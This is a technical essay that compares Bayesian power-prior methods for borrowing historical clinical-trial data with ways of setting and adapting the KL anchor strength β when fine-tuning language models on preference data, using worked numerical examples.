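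Repeated labels can identify these pairs. If 73% of all raters would choose the preferred response, a majority of five new raters will confirm the label 87% of the time. If only 27% would, the majority will confirm it 13% of the time. The developer also has to relabel a random sample of pairs with positive margins, because correcting errors only in pairs with negative margins would gradually make the dataset match the reference's rankings.

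Comparing the two samples shows whether the reference helps identify labeling errors. If new raters overturn 40% of the labels on negative pairs and 15% on positive ones, the reference is useful for this and deserves some weight. If they overturn about 25% in both, it isn't. For data such as UltraFeedback, which a language model scored, people or at least a different model should do the relabeling, since the same model would repeat its biases.

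**Real disagreement.** Any disagreement that remains after these tests is closer to what a statistician would call a conflict, and it may be concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* that measured patient characteristics, such as age, can explain part of the difference between two trial populations, and some methods adjust for them before borrowing any information. Preference data can similarly be broken down by topic. An overall share of 45% could mean 45% everywhere, or 40% on most prompts and 80% on requests for medical advice, where the raters want caution that the reference never learned. In the second case, lowering β for the whole dataset would be a poor remedy.

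A small group's share can differ from the average by chance. With 200 pairs, the standard error of a share near one half is 3.5 percentage points, and among 20 topics, one will probably lie two standard errors from the average.

These tests use the reference before training because a trained model's mistakes can have causes other than conflict between the reference and the data. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a case in which DPO reverses a preference even though every reference margin is zero and the labels are perfect. The three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable parameter, so raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely,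 even though the second has the highest reward. The reversal comes from the model's limited flexibility and the uneven choice of pairs.

### A procedure for preference data

The steps below combine the trial checks with these tests and need no training run. Nobody has yet tried the combination on a real model.

1. Set aside about 2,000 labelled pairs that training won't use. Record the reference's log-probability for each response, along with its length and the topic of the prompt. Write down now what size of conflict would change the plan.
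2. Calculate how often the reference ranks pairs as the raters did. Compare this with 50%, and with the average of σ(β × |margin|) at the intended β. A large gap from the second figure means that β gives the reference more credit than it has earned on these pairs.
3. Repeat the calculation with per-token margins, and again with pairs of similar length.
4. Choose 200 pairs with negative margins and 200 with positive ones, and have five new raters judge each pair without seeing the old label or the margin. If they overturn many labels in both groups, collect better labels before adjusting the anchor.
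5. Use the new votes to estimate how many pairs are past the reversal threshold. A vote of four to one suggests a reward lead of about log 4 = 1.4 points, so at β = 0.1 the best policy stays on the wrong side of any pair with a margin below −14 nats. Five votes give only a crude estimate for one pair, so rely on the share across the sample.
6. Look at the remaining disagreement by topic, and confirm any outlying topic on fresh pairs. If it is confined to a few topics and the raters are right, add demonstrations on those topics to the supervised fine-tuning data and rebuild the reference. If it is spread evenly, include a smaller β or clipped margins among the settings to test. Where the reference is the better authority, for instance because raters reward confident factual errors, keep the anchor and correct the labels.

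## Letting trial data set the exponent

A conflict check can show that old and new patients differ, but it doesn't supply an exponent. Dynamic borrowing methods calculate the exponent, and so the old trial's weight, partly from the new results. Of the 184 Bayesian borrowing methods that Wang and colleagues found, 164 adapt the weight to the data and 20 fix it in advance.

The methods can give very different results for the same data. In the running example, where 30 of 100 old patients and 20 of 40 new ones responded, common choices give the old trial the weight of anywhere from 5 to 78 patients.

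### The exponent that best predicts the new trial

In *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes*, Gravestock and Held (2017) use empirical Bayes, which means they estimate part of the prior from the new data. They calculate how probable the new result would have been under each exponent and keep the one that makes it most probable.

In the example, the prior at exponent a0 is Beta(1 + 30·a0, 1 + 70·a0). Averaged over this prior, the probability of 20 responders among 40 patients is

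m(a0) = C(40, 20) · B(21 + 30·a0, 21 + 70·a0) / B(1 + 30·a0, 1 + 70·a0)

C(40, 20) is the number of ways to choose 20 patients from 40, and B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta distribution's total probability 1. Statisticians call m(a0) the marginal likelihood.

| Exponent a0 | Probability of 20 responders in 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% |
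| 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1.0% |

At a0 = 0, every number of responders from 0 to 40 is equally likely, so 20 has a probability of 1/41. At a0 = 1, the prior is concentrated near 30%, which makes 20 responders unlikely. The probability of 20 responders is highest near a0 = 0.05, so empirical Bayes counts the old trial as about 5 patients and estimates the response rate at 0.48.

For normally distributed estimates there is an exact formula, as *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) notes. With one old trial and a flat initial prior, it works out as

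a0 = v_old / (gap² − v_new)

where the gap is the difference between the two estimates and each v is a trial's sampling variance. In the example, the squared gap is 0.04, v_new is 0.00625 and v_old is 0.0021, so a0 is 0.06. The rule inflates the old trial's variance until the observed gap looks ordinary.

If the squared gap is smaller than the sum of the two variances, chance could explain it, and the exponent is 1. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) gives an example in which 12 of 40 patients in the old trial responded. Empirical Bayes then borrows the old trial in full if 9 to 16 of 40 patients in the new trial respond (22.5% to 40%). When trials are small, the method can therefore pool populations that differ substantially.

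Empirical Bayes also treats its chosen exponent as known, but the table shows that it is uncertain. The new result is only 1.4 times as probable at the best exponent as at 0, and 3.6 times as probable as at 1.

### A prior for the exponent

The normalised power prior allows for this uncertainty by giving a0 a prior of its own, usually a beta distribution. The joint prior is

prior(θ, a0) = [L(θ; old data)^a0 × p0(θ) / K(a0)] × p(a0)

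where K(a0) is the integral of L(θ; old data)^a0 × p0(θ) over θ. An earlier version left out K(a0). Duan, Ye and Smith added it in 2006, and Neuenschwander, Branson and Spiegelhalter explained in 2009 why it was necessary.

Multiplying a likelihood by a constant shouldn't change any conclusion, but *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes how it can when the exponent a0 varies. The old trial's likelihood can be written as θ^30 × (1 − θ)^70, or as that expression times C(100, 30), which is about 3 × 10^25. The constant cancels when the posterior is rescaled at a fixed exponent. If a0 varies, the factor C(100, 30)^a0 remains and shifts the posterior towards larger exponents.

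Suppose p(a0) is uniform and the analyst leaves out K(a0). Before any new patient enrols, the first way of writing the likelihood favours a0 = 0 over a0 = 1 by about 3 × 10^27 to 1, and the second favours it by 101 to 1. Dividing by K(a0) removes the discrepancy and restores the uniform prior the analyst intended.

After the new trial, the posterior for a0 is proportional to p(a0) × m(a0). If p(a0) is uniform, the posterior has the same shape as the marginal likelihood in the table. The posterior mean of a0 is 0.38, which is equivalent to 38 old patients, and the estimated response rate is 0.42. The probability that a0 exceeds 0.5 has fallen only from 50% to 33%.

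Han, Ye and Wang (2022), in *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, point out that the empirical Bayes exponent is the peak of this same posterior. The figures of 5 and 38 patients therefore differ because one comes from the peak of a long, flat curve and the other from its average.

Han and colleagues also warn about initial priors so vague that their total probability is infinite. With such a prior, K(a0) can be infinite at small exponents, which rules those exponents out. In their example with 10 old observations and a standard vague prior, a0 had to exceed 0.1 however badly the old and new data conflicted. A flat prior on a response rate avoids this problem because the rate lies between 0 and 1.

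### Modelling the gap directly

A power prior assumes that both trials estimate the same θ and discounts the old evidence about it. Commensurate priors instead give each trial its own parameter. *A Bayesian Bootstrap Approach for Dynamic Borrowing for Minimizing Mean Squared Error* describes a simple version, in which

θ_new ~ Normal(θ_old, η)

That 2024 paper uses η for the variance of the difference between the trials' parameters. When η = 0, the trials share one parameter, and as η grows, the old trial loses its influence.

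For normal estimates with a flat prior on θ_old, the old estimate has variance v_old + η as evidence about θ_new. A power prior would give it variance v_old/a0. Setting the two equal gives

a0 = v_old / (v_old + η)

If true response rates typically differ by 5 percentage points between trials, η is 0.0025 and the old trial in the example is worth 46 patients. It is worth 17 patients if the typical difference is 10 points, and 5 if it is 20 points.

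Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, prove a matching result for a model in which both trials' parameters come from a common normal distribution with variance τ². The power prior gives the same posterior if

a0 = 1 / (1 + 2τ²/v_old)

The difference between two independent draws from that distribution has variance 2τ², which serves as η. Choosing an exponent is therefore equivalent to assuming how much true rates vary from trial to trial.

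Commensurate priors can discount more selectively than a single exponent. In the regression version that Chen and colleagues describe, each coefficient has its own allowance for change, so an analyst can borrow the effect of age while largely ignoring the old trial's baseline response rate. For several old trials, *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) writes each old parameter as the new one plus a bias. One option is to give the biases a horseshoe prior, which pulls small biases strongly towards zero but leaves large ones almost unchanged. The model can then stop borrowing from one incompatible trial while still borrowing from the others.

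The new data can adjust η only if the analyst puts a prior on η or estimates it. With one old trial and one new one, η is as hard to estimate as a0.

### What one pair of trials can reveal

*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that the posterior for a0 doesn't approach 1 as the trials grow, even if new results match old ones perfectly. With a Beta(p, q) prior on a0, perfect agreement and unlimited new data lead only to a Beta(p + 1/2, q) posterior. If the prior is uniform, the average of a0 rises from 0.5 to at most 0.6.

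The reason is that a higher exponent makes matching results only slightly more probable. Doubling the exponent halves the variance of the prior, which raises its peak by a factor of √2. So even an enormous new trial that exactly matches the old estimate favours a0 = 1 over a0 = 0.5 by only 1.4 to 1. Enlarging both trials doesn't improve these odds.

Pawel and colleagues illustrate this with two trials of the antibiotics fidaxomicin and vancomycin, each with more than 500 patients. The ratio of success rates was 1.17 in the first trial and 1.16 in the second. Despite this near-perfect agreement, the posterior for a0 hardly differed from its uniform prior.

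Conflict between the old and new estimates is more informative about the exponent than agreement is, but only slightly so when the estimates are moderately far apart. Even if the new estimate has no sampling error and lies three old standard errors from the old estimate, the exponent's posterior has only a slight peak, at about 0.1.

They explain that information about a0 depends on the number of datasets rather than the number of patients. Because a0 corresponds to a variance between trials, learning it from one old and one new trial is like estimating a variance from two observations. Adding patients makes those two observations more precise but doesn't add more observations. In the running example, a single gap of 20 points could come from populations that usually differ by that much, or from an unusual pair of populations that usually differ by 5.

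*Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) extends both sides of the result to generalised linear models. As both trials grow in proportion, the posterior for a0 concentrates at zero if the two estimates differ by any fixed amount, but it doesn't concentrate at one even if the datasets agree perfectly.

The number of parameters can change this. For a model with p coefficients and identical datasets, Shen and colleagues find that the large-sample posterior is proportional to

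(a0 / (a0 + 1))^(p/2) × p(a0)

As p grows, the exponent's posterior does concentrate at 1, since each coefficient adds another comparison between the trials. Shen and colleagues caution that this may make the method sensitive to overfitting. Reassuringly, they also prove that for normal data, at any sample size, high exponents get more posterior probability when the trials agree perfectly than when they disagree at all.

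### A vanishing exponent can be right

Reznik argues that the collapse to zero is correct, even though a difference of one percentage point would eventually cause it. Under his formula, the best exponent also shrinks towards zero as the old trial grows, while the number of patients borrowed levels off.

Suppose both trials in the example were ten times larger, with 300 of 1,000 patients responding in the old trial and 200 of 400 in the new one. The normal formula for empirical Bayes would lower the exponent from 0.06 to 0.005. The old trial would still count as about 5 patients, close to the 6 that Reznik's formula gives for true rates of 30% and 50%.

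The normalised power prior also settles at a finite amount of borrowing. When the gap is many old standard errors wide and p(a0) is uniform, Pawel and colleagues' limiting formula gives an average exponent of about 3·v_old/gap². In this example, that amounts to borrowing 16 patients, about three times Reznik's optimum, however large the trials become. The old trial therefore still contributes to the estimate even as a0 collapses.

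Reznik does regard it as a real loss that the exponent fails to reach 1 when the old and new data agree perfectly. If the populations are identical, an exponent fixed at 0.6 would reduce predictive accuracy by just under 0.06 nats for a single response rate. The analyst may notice the wider interval more. With 40 new patients and 100 compatible old ones, an exponent of 0.6 makes the standard deviation about 18% larger than full pooling would.

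### Choosing a better prior for the exponent

One pair of trials provides little information about a0, so the prior on a0 strongly affects the answer. Shen and colleagues propose choosing this prior by how it behaves in two imagined trials, one whose results match the old ones exactly and one whose results differ from them by a "maximum tolerable difference", at which the analyst would want little borrowing.

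The ideal posterior for a0 is Beta(10, 1), concentrated near 1, in the first case and Beta(1, 10), concentrated near 0, in the second. A computer search finds the beta prior that minimises

w · KL(posterior under agreement, Beta(10, 1)) + (1 − w) · KL(posterior at the maximum difference, Beta(1, 10))

The weight w reflects how much the analyst values borrowing from compatible data compared with avoiding incompatible data. Shen and colleagues set it to 0.5.

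For yes-or-no outcomes with 30 patients in each trial, a maximum difference of 60 percentage points led to a Beta(1.7, 0.5) prior, which favours high exponents but allows low ones when the trials conflict strongly. A maximum difference of 20 points led to Beta(3.2, 3.3), centred near one half, because trials of 30 patients can't reliably distinguish such a gap from no gap. Shen and colleagues recommend a maximum difference no larger than the old trial's treatment effect. In a small trial of a moderately effective drug, following that advice can produce a prior that favours neither high nor low exponents.

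A second criterion minimises the average squared error of the final estimate across the same two cases. In simulations with normal data, the resulting priors reduced this error by 5% to 12% compared with a uniform prior. They also borrowed more cautiously than the priors from the first criterion. The improvement is modest and applies only to the two gaps the analyst specified.

### Exponents from a measure of conflict

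Another approach computes the exponent directly from a measure of disagreement. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* gives one such measure, a two-sided version of Box's p-value, which is twice the smaller of the two tail probabilities under the prior. For the full-weight prior in the example, the probability of 20 or more responders is 0.02, so p is 0.04.

The p-value alone doesn't determine how much to borrow, because analysts can respond to conflict using different rules. One who used the p-value as the exponent would count the old trial as 4 patients. Another who used the largest exponent that kept p above 0.05 would set a0 at about 0.75 and count the trial as 75 patients.

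Using the p-value itself as the exponent also discards good data when there is no conflict. If the populations are identical, p is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so on average the rule discards half of the trial's information. Practical rules therefore calibrate how the exponent depends on conflict. In *Dynamic borrowing through empirical power priors that control type I error*, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues choose the exponent to limit false positives.

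*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* uses the probability that the two response rates are practically equivalent as the exponent. This is easier to interpret, because the analyst has to say how large a difference would matter. In the running example, the probability that the rates lie within 10 percentage points of each other is about 0.14, and within 15 points it is about 0.30. Widening the margin from 10 to 15 points therefore roughly doubles the borrowing, but clinicians can at least debate the margin in terms they understand.

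### Mixing an informative prior with a vague one

A robust mixture prior keeps the old trial at full strength but allows for the possibility that it is irrelevant. In the example,

prior(θ) = w × Beta(31, 71) + (1 − w) × Beta(1, 1)

The first component, the informative one, is the posterior from the old trial, and the second is vague. When there are several old trials, statisticians usually build the informative component from a meta-analysis that allows for differences between the trials. Gravestock and Held give the vague component a weight of 0.1, so w is 0.9.

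Bayes' theorem updates this weight according to how well each component predicted the new data:

new w = w · m_old / (w · m_old + (1 − w) · m_vague)

In the first table, the probability of 20 responders is 0.0097 with the old trial at full strength and 0.0244 with the vague prior. The new weight is therefore 0.0088 / (0.0088 + 0.0024) = 0.78. The posterior is a mixture of Beta(51, 91), which pools the two trials, and Beta(21, 21), which ignores the old one. Its mean is 0.39.

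The weight stays high because the result was only 2.5 times as likely under the vague prior as under the old trial's prior, and the initial odds favoured the old trial by 9 to 1. If the conflict had been larger, with 30 of the 40 new patients responding, the weight would have fallen to about 0.0003.

The next table compares the methods on two possible new trials. In one, 12 of 40 patients respond, which matches the old rate exactly. The other is the running example.

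| Method | Weight on old trial, 12 of 40 respond | Weight on old trial, 20 of 40 respond | Estimated rate, 20 of 40 respond | Standard deviation, 20 of 40 respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bayes | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.072 |
| Normalised power prior, uniform on a0 (average) | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.070 |
| Mixture, initial weight 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.077 |
| Mixture, initial weight 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.093 |

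Empirical Bayes reacts most sharply, and the normalised power prior hardly distinguishes the two trials. Empirical Bayes comes closest to the right answer if the true rates are 30% and 50%, but it discards most of a useful trial if both are 35% and the gap is due to chance. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of error because atypical new data can influence both the weight and the estimate.

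A mixture weight of 0.78 also doesn't add the precision of 78 extra patients. In the example, borrowing moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.39, but the standard deviation is 0.077, compared with 0.076 for the new trial alone. The two components have peaks 14 percentage points apart, and uncertainty about which one applies cancels the precision gained from the old data. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) expresses this as an identity in which the posterior's effective sample size equals the new sample size plus the weighted contributions of the two components, minus a penalty for their disagreement.

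The result depends on the vague component too. Replacing Beta(1, 1) with Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard vague prior, raises the updated weight from 0.78 to 0.85. Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts more probability on rates near 0 and 1, so it gives 20 responders a lower probability, which shifts weight toward the old trial.

### What a fine-tuner may lack

Empirical Bayes, the normalised power prior and the mixture all need the probability of the new data averaged over a prior. For one response rate, calculating this takes one line of algebra. For larger models, Ye and colleagues calculate K(a0) at a grid of exponents and interpolate, which requires samples from the discounted old posterior at each point. If θ were the parameters of a language model, each sample would be a complete network that fits the discounted pretraining data, and no developer could afford to produce enough of them.

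Working with responses instead of parameters removes part of the problem, because the normalising constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as it does in DPO. This can make the calculation for preference pairs simpler than the full trial method, but the reference model still has nothing equivalent to the old trial's patient count.

A mixture also needs a sensible vague alternative. For text, a uniform distribution over tokens would be useless. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it gives each token a log-probability of −10.8. If the reference averages −1, its log-probability for a single 200-token response is almost 2,000 nats higher, and no realistic initial weight could offset that. For preference pairs, a coin toss between the two responses would be a fairer alternative, but it only tests whether the reference can rank answers, not whether it writes good ones.

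To use a commensurate prior well, a developer would need several comparable preference datasets to learn how far raters' judgments usually lie from a reference. With a million pairs from one group of raters, the developer may measure one gap very accurately but learn little about how the gap varies between groups. Dividing the pairs by topic would provide more comparisons, but the topics would share the same raters and instructions. Calibrating the conflict-based rules instead requires simulating many new trials with known true rates. A statistician can simulate thousands of trials in minutes, but a developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning to see how each rule affects the finished model.

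All these methods also judge the old data by the new, but a learned reward may itself be wrong. A developer would need an independent check on the preference labels before letting disagreement with the reference model reduce β. The data should also not depend on the weight being chosen. A statistician's choice of exponent doesn't change how new patients respond, but in reinforcement learning β affects which responses the model produces, and therefore which evidence is collected next.

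## Adapting the anchor during fine-tuning

New trial results contain a little information about the best a0, but preference pairs contain none about β if the policy can represent any distribution. In that case, a rule that adjusts β during fine-tuning has to use something other than how well the model fits the pairs. The published rules adjust β based on the distance from the reference, how far training has moved a pair, variation among raters, or the number of training steps. Hardly any use evidence that the reference is wrong, which is a statistician's main reason for lowering a0.

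### Why the training loss can't choose β

DPO predicts that raters will choose the preferred response with probability σ(β × shift). The shift is the policy margin minus the reference margin, or how many nats training has moved the pair towards its label. Suppose some reward r fits the preference data best. At strength β, the policy π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z has a shift of Δr/β on each pair, so

β × shift = β × (Δr/β) = Δr

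β cancels. For every β there is a policy that gives every choice the same probability, and therefore has the same loss.

In the earlier prompt, the reference gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1, and that answer leads by one reward point. The best policy gives it a probability of 0.9996 at β = 0.1 and 0.23 at β = 1. These are log-odds shifts from the reference of 10 nats and 1 nat, but both policies imply that 73% of raters choose this answer. Both also have an average loss of 0.58, so a developer could not tell them apart from the loss alone.

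In the trial example, the new results were most probable at a0 = 0.05, though not by much. The exponent affects that probability because both trials measure the same response rate, so the old patients' results limit which new results are plausible. DPO's reward, by contrast, can take any value, so it absorbs any change the developer makes to β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in the ratings themselves: multiplying all the rewards for a prompt and the raters' noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged.

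Even though real networks can't represent every distribution, they can still reach the same loss with different values of β. In a log-linear policy, the simplest kind with limited capacity, the shift on each pair is proportional to the change in the parameters, so halving β and doubling the parameter change gives the same loss. Large networks behave roughly this way for small parameter changes. The loss begins to depend on β only when the network can't move far enough in the direction the data favour, and that limit comes from the network, not the reference.

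Early stopping makes the loss depend on β in a misleading way. Suppose every preferred response leads by one point, and training has so far moved every pair by 5 nats. The best-fitting β is then 1/5 = 0.2. After 20 nats, it is 0.05. A β trained along with the policy would therefore fall as training went on, however good the reference was. Stopping short of the optimum is normal. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a known reward, so they could estimate the best possible policy. Their trained policies still fell well short of it after 2 million sampled continuations, and more training closed most of the gap.

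### Holding the divergence near a target

Ziegler and colleagues also introduced an early adaptive rule. They had found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made the models hard to compare. So in some experiments they chose the distance and let β vary:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

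new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" adjusts the KL penalty coefficient β during training to keep the model near a target KL divergence from its pretrained reference. If the target is 10 nats and the model is at 10.5, β rises by 0.5% in one update. At 12 nats or more, it rises by 2%, the most that one update allows, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The paper uses targets of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token.

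The rule solves the problem of units, because multiplying every reward by 10 leads the controller to a β ten times larger. But, oddly, it also tightens the anchor as the reward disagrees more strongly with the reference, and loosens it when the reward gives hardly any reason to depart from the reference. In the earlier prompt, the reference gives response B a probability of 0.2. With a target of 0.11 nats, the controller settles at β = 1 if B leads by one point, at 2 if B leads by two points, and at 0.1 if B leads by a tenth of a point. B ends with a probability of 0.40 in all three cases.

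That behaviour makes sense if the developer trusts the reward model only within a certain distance of the reference, but it doesn't help the developer choose that distance. The controller can also be unstable. In an ablation in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), reward began to fall midway through a run with an adaptive controller, because the policy had moved so far that the penalty dominated the reward. Without KL control, the same algorithm reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence.

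A more recent rule scales the penalty on each answer by its reward. Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used it in *GuirlVG* to train a model to find buttons and other elements in screenshots. Their algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. They multiplied β by each answer's reward divided by the maximum possible reward, so an answer with half the maximum reward incurs half the penalty. They reasoned that high-reward answers are the most likely to cause over-optimisation.

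| Setting | Accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Fixed β = 0.04 | 83.4% |
| Fixed β = 0.0001 | 85.6% |
| No penalty | 84.7% |
| Scaled by reward, β = 0.0001 | 87.4% |
| Scaled by reward, β = 0.000001 | 77.5% |

The bottom row casts doubt on the gain of 1.8 points. A β of one millionth is almost no penalty, but accuracy was 7 points lower than with no penalty, so differences between runs may be larger than the effect of the rule. The reward here also depends on whether the predicted point lands inside the right element, so the penalty is heaviest on answers that are mostly correct.

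### Scaling β by the reward gap

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) adjust β using the preference pairs. They first compared two versions of Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains human choices between replies from an AI assistant. In the original pairs, the two replies are often similar in quality. The second version widens the gap by replacing each rejected reply with one from a small fine-tuned model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a larger β helped on the wide-gap pairs.

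They concluded that close pairs deserve a weak anchor and easy pairs a strong one. To measure the gap during training, they use DPO's implicit reward gap, M = β0 × shift, where β0 is the starting strength, usually 0.1. The strength for a batch of pairs is

β = β0 × [1 + a × (average M in the batch − M0)]

M0 is a running average of M over earlier batches, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly β responds. A filter also selects 80% of each batch, favouring pairs whose M is close to M0, so that outliers have less influence.

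Giving each pair its own β, by using that pair's M in the formula, did worse than ordinary DPO, while a β for each batch did better. When wide-gap pairs made up 10% of the data, the win rate was 50.2% for ordinary DPO, 57.7% with a β for each batch and 49.2% with a β for each pair. When they made up 40%, the win rates were 29.2%, 34.9% and 16.8%.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from changing β. Averages over randomly chosen batches don't differ much. If M has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, its average over 64 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.125, so with a = 0.5, β typically varies by about 6%. Wu and colleagues also tested the varying β and the filter separately. For a 410-million-parameter model, the win rate was 26.2% with DPO, 27.2% with a varying β alone, 29.0% with the filter alone and 30.2% with both. At 2.8 billion parameters, the varying β helped more than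 the filter, raising the win rate from 51.5% to 55.2%.

M measures how far the policy has moved from the reference towards the label, not whether the reference is wrong. It is zero for every pair at the start of training, whatever the reference margin, and grows as the policy learns the pair. A negative M means that the policy has moved away from the label, which Wu and colleagues treat as a possible sign of a labelling error. Applied to single pairs, their formula lowers β when M is negative and so weakens the anchor where the label is most doubtful.

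### Testing a small change in β

Lee and colleagues set β for each pair by estimating what a slightly different β would do. Their method, ε-DPO, compares the current β with a weaker β/(1 + ε) and a stronger β/(1 − ε), where ε is small. Training a model at each strength would take far too much compute, so they use the geometric-mixing formula from *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* to estimate the other two models from the current policy's and the reference's token scores, which DPO already computes.

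If the policy margin rises steadily as β falls, the method uses the smaller β for that pair. If the margin rises as β increases, it uses the larger one. Otherwise β stays the same. After the update, the average of the β values used in the batch becomes the new starting β.

The test has a simple approximate form, which can be derived from their mixing formula. Changing β to β/(1 + ε) changes the policy margin by about

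ε × [shift − (D_w − D_l)]

D_w is the sum of the KL divergences between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions at every position in the preferred response, and D_l is the same sum for the rejected response. The rule therefore loosens the anchor when training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response over the rejected one by more than the difference between D_w and D_l, which measure the policy's general drift on each response.

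Suppose a pair has a reference margin of −20 nats and a current policy margin of −5. If the label is right, both models rank the pair wrongly, the reference by a much larger margin. Let β = 0.1 and D_w exceed D_l by 6 nats.

The shift is −5 − (−20) = 15 nats, so M = 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. With a running average M0 of 0.5 and a = 0.5, the per-pair version of β-DPO sets β to 0.1 × [1 + 0.5 × (1.5 − 0.5)] = 0.15, which tightens the anchor by half on a pair the model hasn't yet learned to rank. The batch version averages M over 64 pairs, so if the other 63 average 0.5, this pair raises β only to 0.1008.

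For ε-DPO with ε = 0.1, the candidate strengths are 0.091 and 0.111. The bracket is 15 − 6 = 9, so the estimated margins are −4.1 at the weaker strength, −5 at the current one and −5.9 at the stronger one. The margin improves as β falls, so the method sets β to 0.091.

The next table repeats the calculation for two more pairs, with the same β, M0 and difference in drift.

| Reference margin | Policy margin | Shift | β-DPO, per pair | ε-DPO |
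|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −5 | 15 | 0.150 | 0.091 |
| +20 | +35 | 15 | 0.150 | 0.091 |
| +5 | +3 | −2 | 0.065 | 0.111 |

The top two rows have the same strengths, even though the reference was wrong about one pair and right about the other, because both rules depend on how far the pair has moved and not on where it started. The two rules also move β in opposite directions in every row. Lee and colleagues found the same when they compared the two criteria on policies trained with DPO.

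The two rules can both improve on DPO because β determines how far the best policy moves and also scales the update from each pair, which is proportional to β · σ(−β × shift). In the bottom row, lowering β to 0.065 reduces the update by 37%, and raising it to 0.111 increases it by 12%. Differentiating the expression shows that a larger β strengthens the update as long as the implicit reward gap is below about 1.28. Weakening the anchor on a pair that the model has barely learned therefore reduces that pair's influence on the training step. Wu and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, so each pair's β acts as a weight on one update and does little to determine where the policy would finally settle.

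Lee and colleagues suspect this is why setting a separate β for each pair failed in β-DPO, since doing so gives confusing examples too little weight. Their own rule gives such examples more weight. Its other effect builds up over time, because each batch's average carries over to the next. With ε = 0.01, if the rule picks the weaker strength for 60% of pairs, the stronger for 30% and neither for 10%, β falls by 0.3% per step. If those shares held for 400 steps, β would fall from 0.1 to 0.03. Once the model has learned most pairs, most shifts are positive, so β may fall mainly because training has progressed.

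The estimates also rely on the current policy being the best one for the current β, which is least true at the start of training. Lee and colleagues suggest this may explain the lower early performance they saw with larger ε.

### A separate strength for each token

A single wrong date can make an answer worse while most of its other words hardly matter. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, therefore give each token its own anchoring strength, β_t. They define a token's credit as c_t = β/β_t, so a token with a credit of 2 has half the usual penalty. The loss for a pair is

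−log σ( Σ c_t · r_t over the preferred response − Σ c_t · r_t over the rejected one )

where r_t is β times the change in the token's log-probability since the reference. With every credit equal to 1, this is ordinary DPO.

They show that if each r_t is a noisy estimate of the token's true reward, the credits with the least total noise are proportional to the size of the true reward divided by the variance of the noise. Since neither quantity is known, they use the size of r_t in place of the first and the reference's entropy at that position in place of the variance. This entropy is high when many next tokens were plausible.

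Suppose a response has two tokens, with r_t of 0.4 and 0.1 and reference entropies of 0.5 and 2 nats. Dividing r_t by entropy gives ratios of 0.8 and 0.05, which become credits of 1.88 and 0.12 when rescaled to average 1. If β = 0.1, the anchor strengths are 0.053 for the first token, where the reference was fairly sure and training has moved the model a lot, and 0.85 for the second. The ratio becomes unstable when entropy is near zero, so Se-DPO trains a small network to compute the credit from r_t and the entropy. By default, the first 4% of training uses ordinary DPO because r_t is close to zero for every token then.

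The small network is trained on the preference loss, which can't determine the overall strength of the anchor. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by forcing the credits in each response to average 1, so the network only redistributes a fixed total. Their loss is also an approximation, because when the strength varies by position, the normalising constants no longer cancel between the two responses as they do in DPO.

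On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with pairs ranked by the reward model ArmoRM, Se-DPO had a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 50.6%, compared with 40.8% for DPO, and an Arena-Hard win rate of 43.3%, compared with 36.2%. When the credits were computed once and then frozen, the win rates were only 41.2% and 38.3%. But on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers out of 10, the model scored 7.9 before preference training, 8.2 after DPO and 6.9 after Se-DPO. This drop is too large to ignore, but Zhao and colleagues leave it for future work.

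This rule comes closer than the others to locating disagreement with the reference, because it loosens the anchor on tokens where the reference was confident and training has moved the model away from its prediction. But training on mislabelled pairs can also move the model away from the reference. A token that moves gets more credit, so it receives a larger update and can move further. The fixed average limits this feedback across a response, but it doesn't ensure that the movement was right.

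### Raters who differ in decisiveness

Two people can prefer the same answer with very different conviction. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model this by making β a random variable. The loss for a pair is

−log( average of σ(β × shift) over the distribution of β )

Training adjusts the distribution along with the policy. They tried two families, lognormal and gamma, both starting with a mean of about 0.1.

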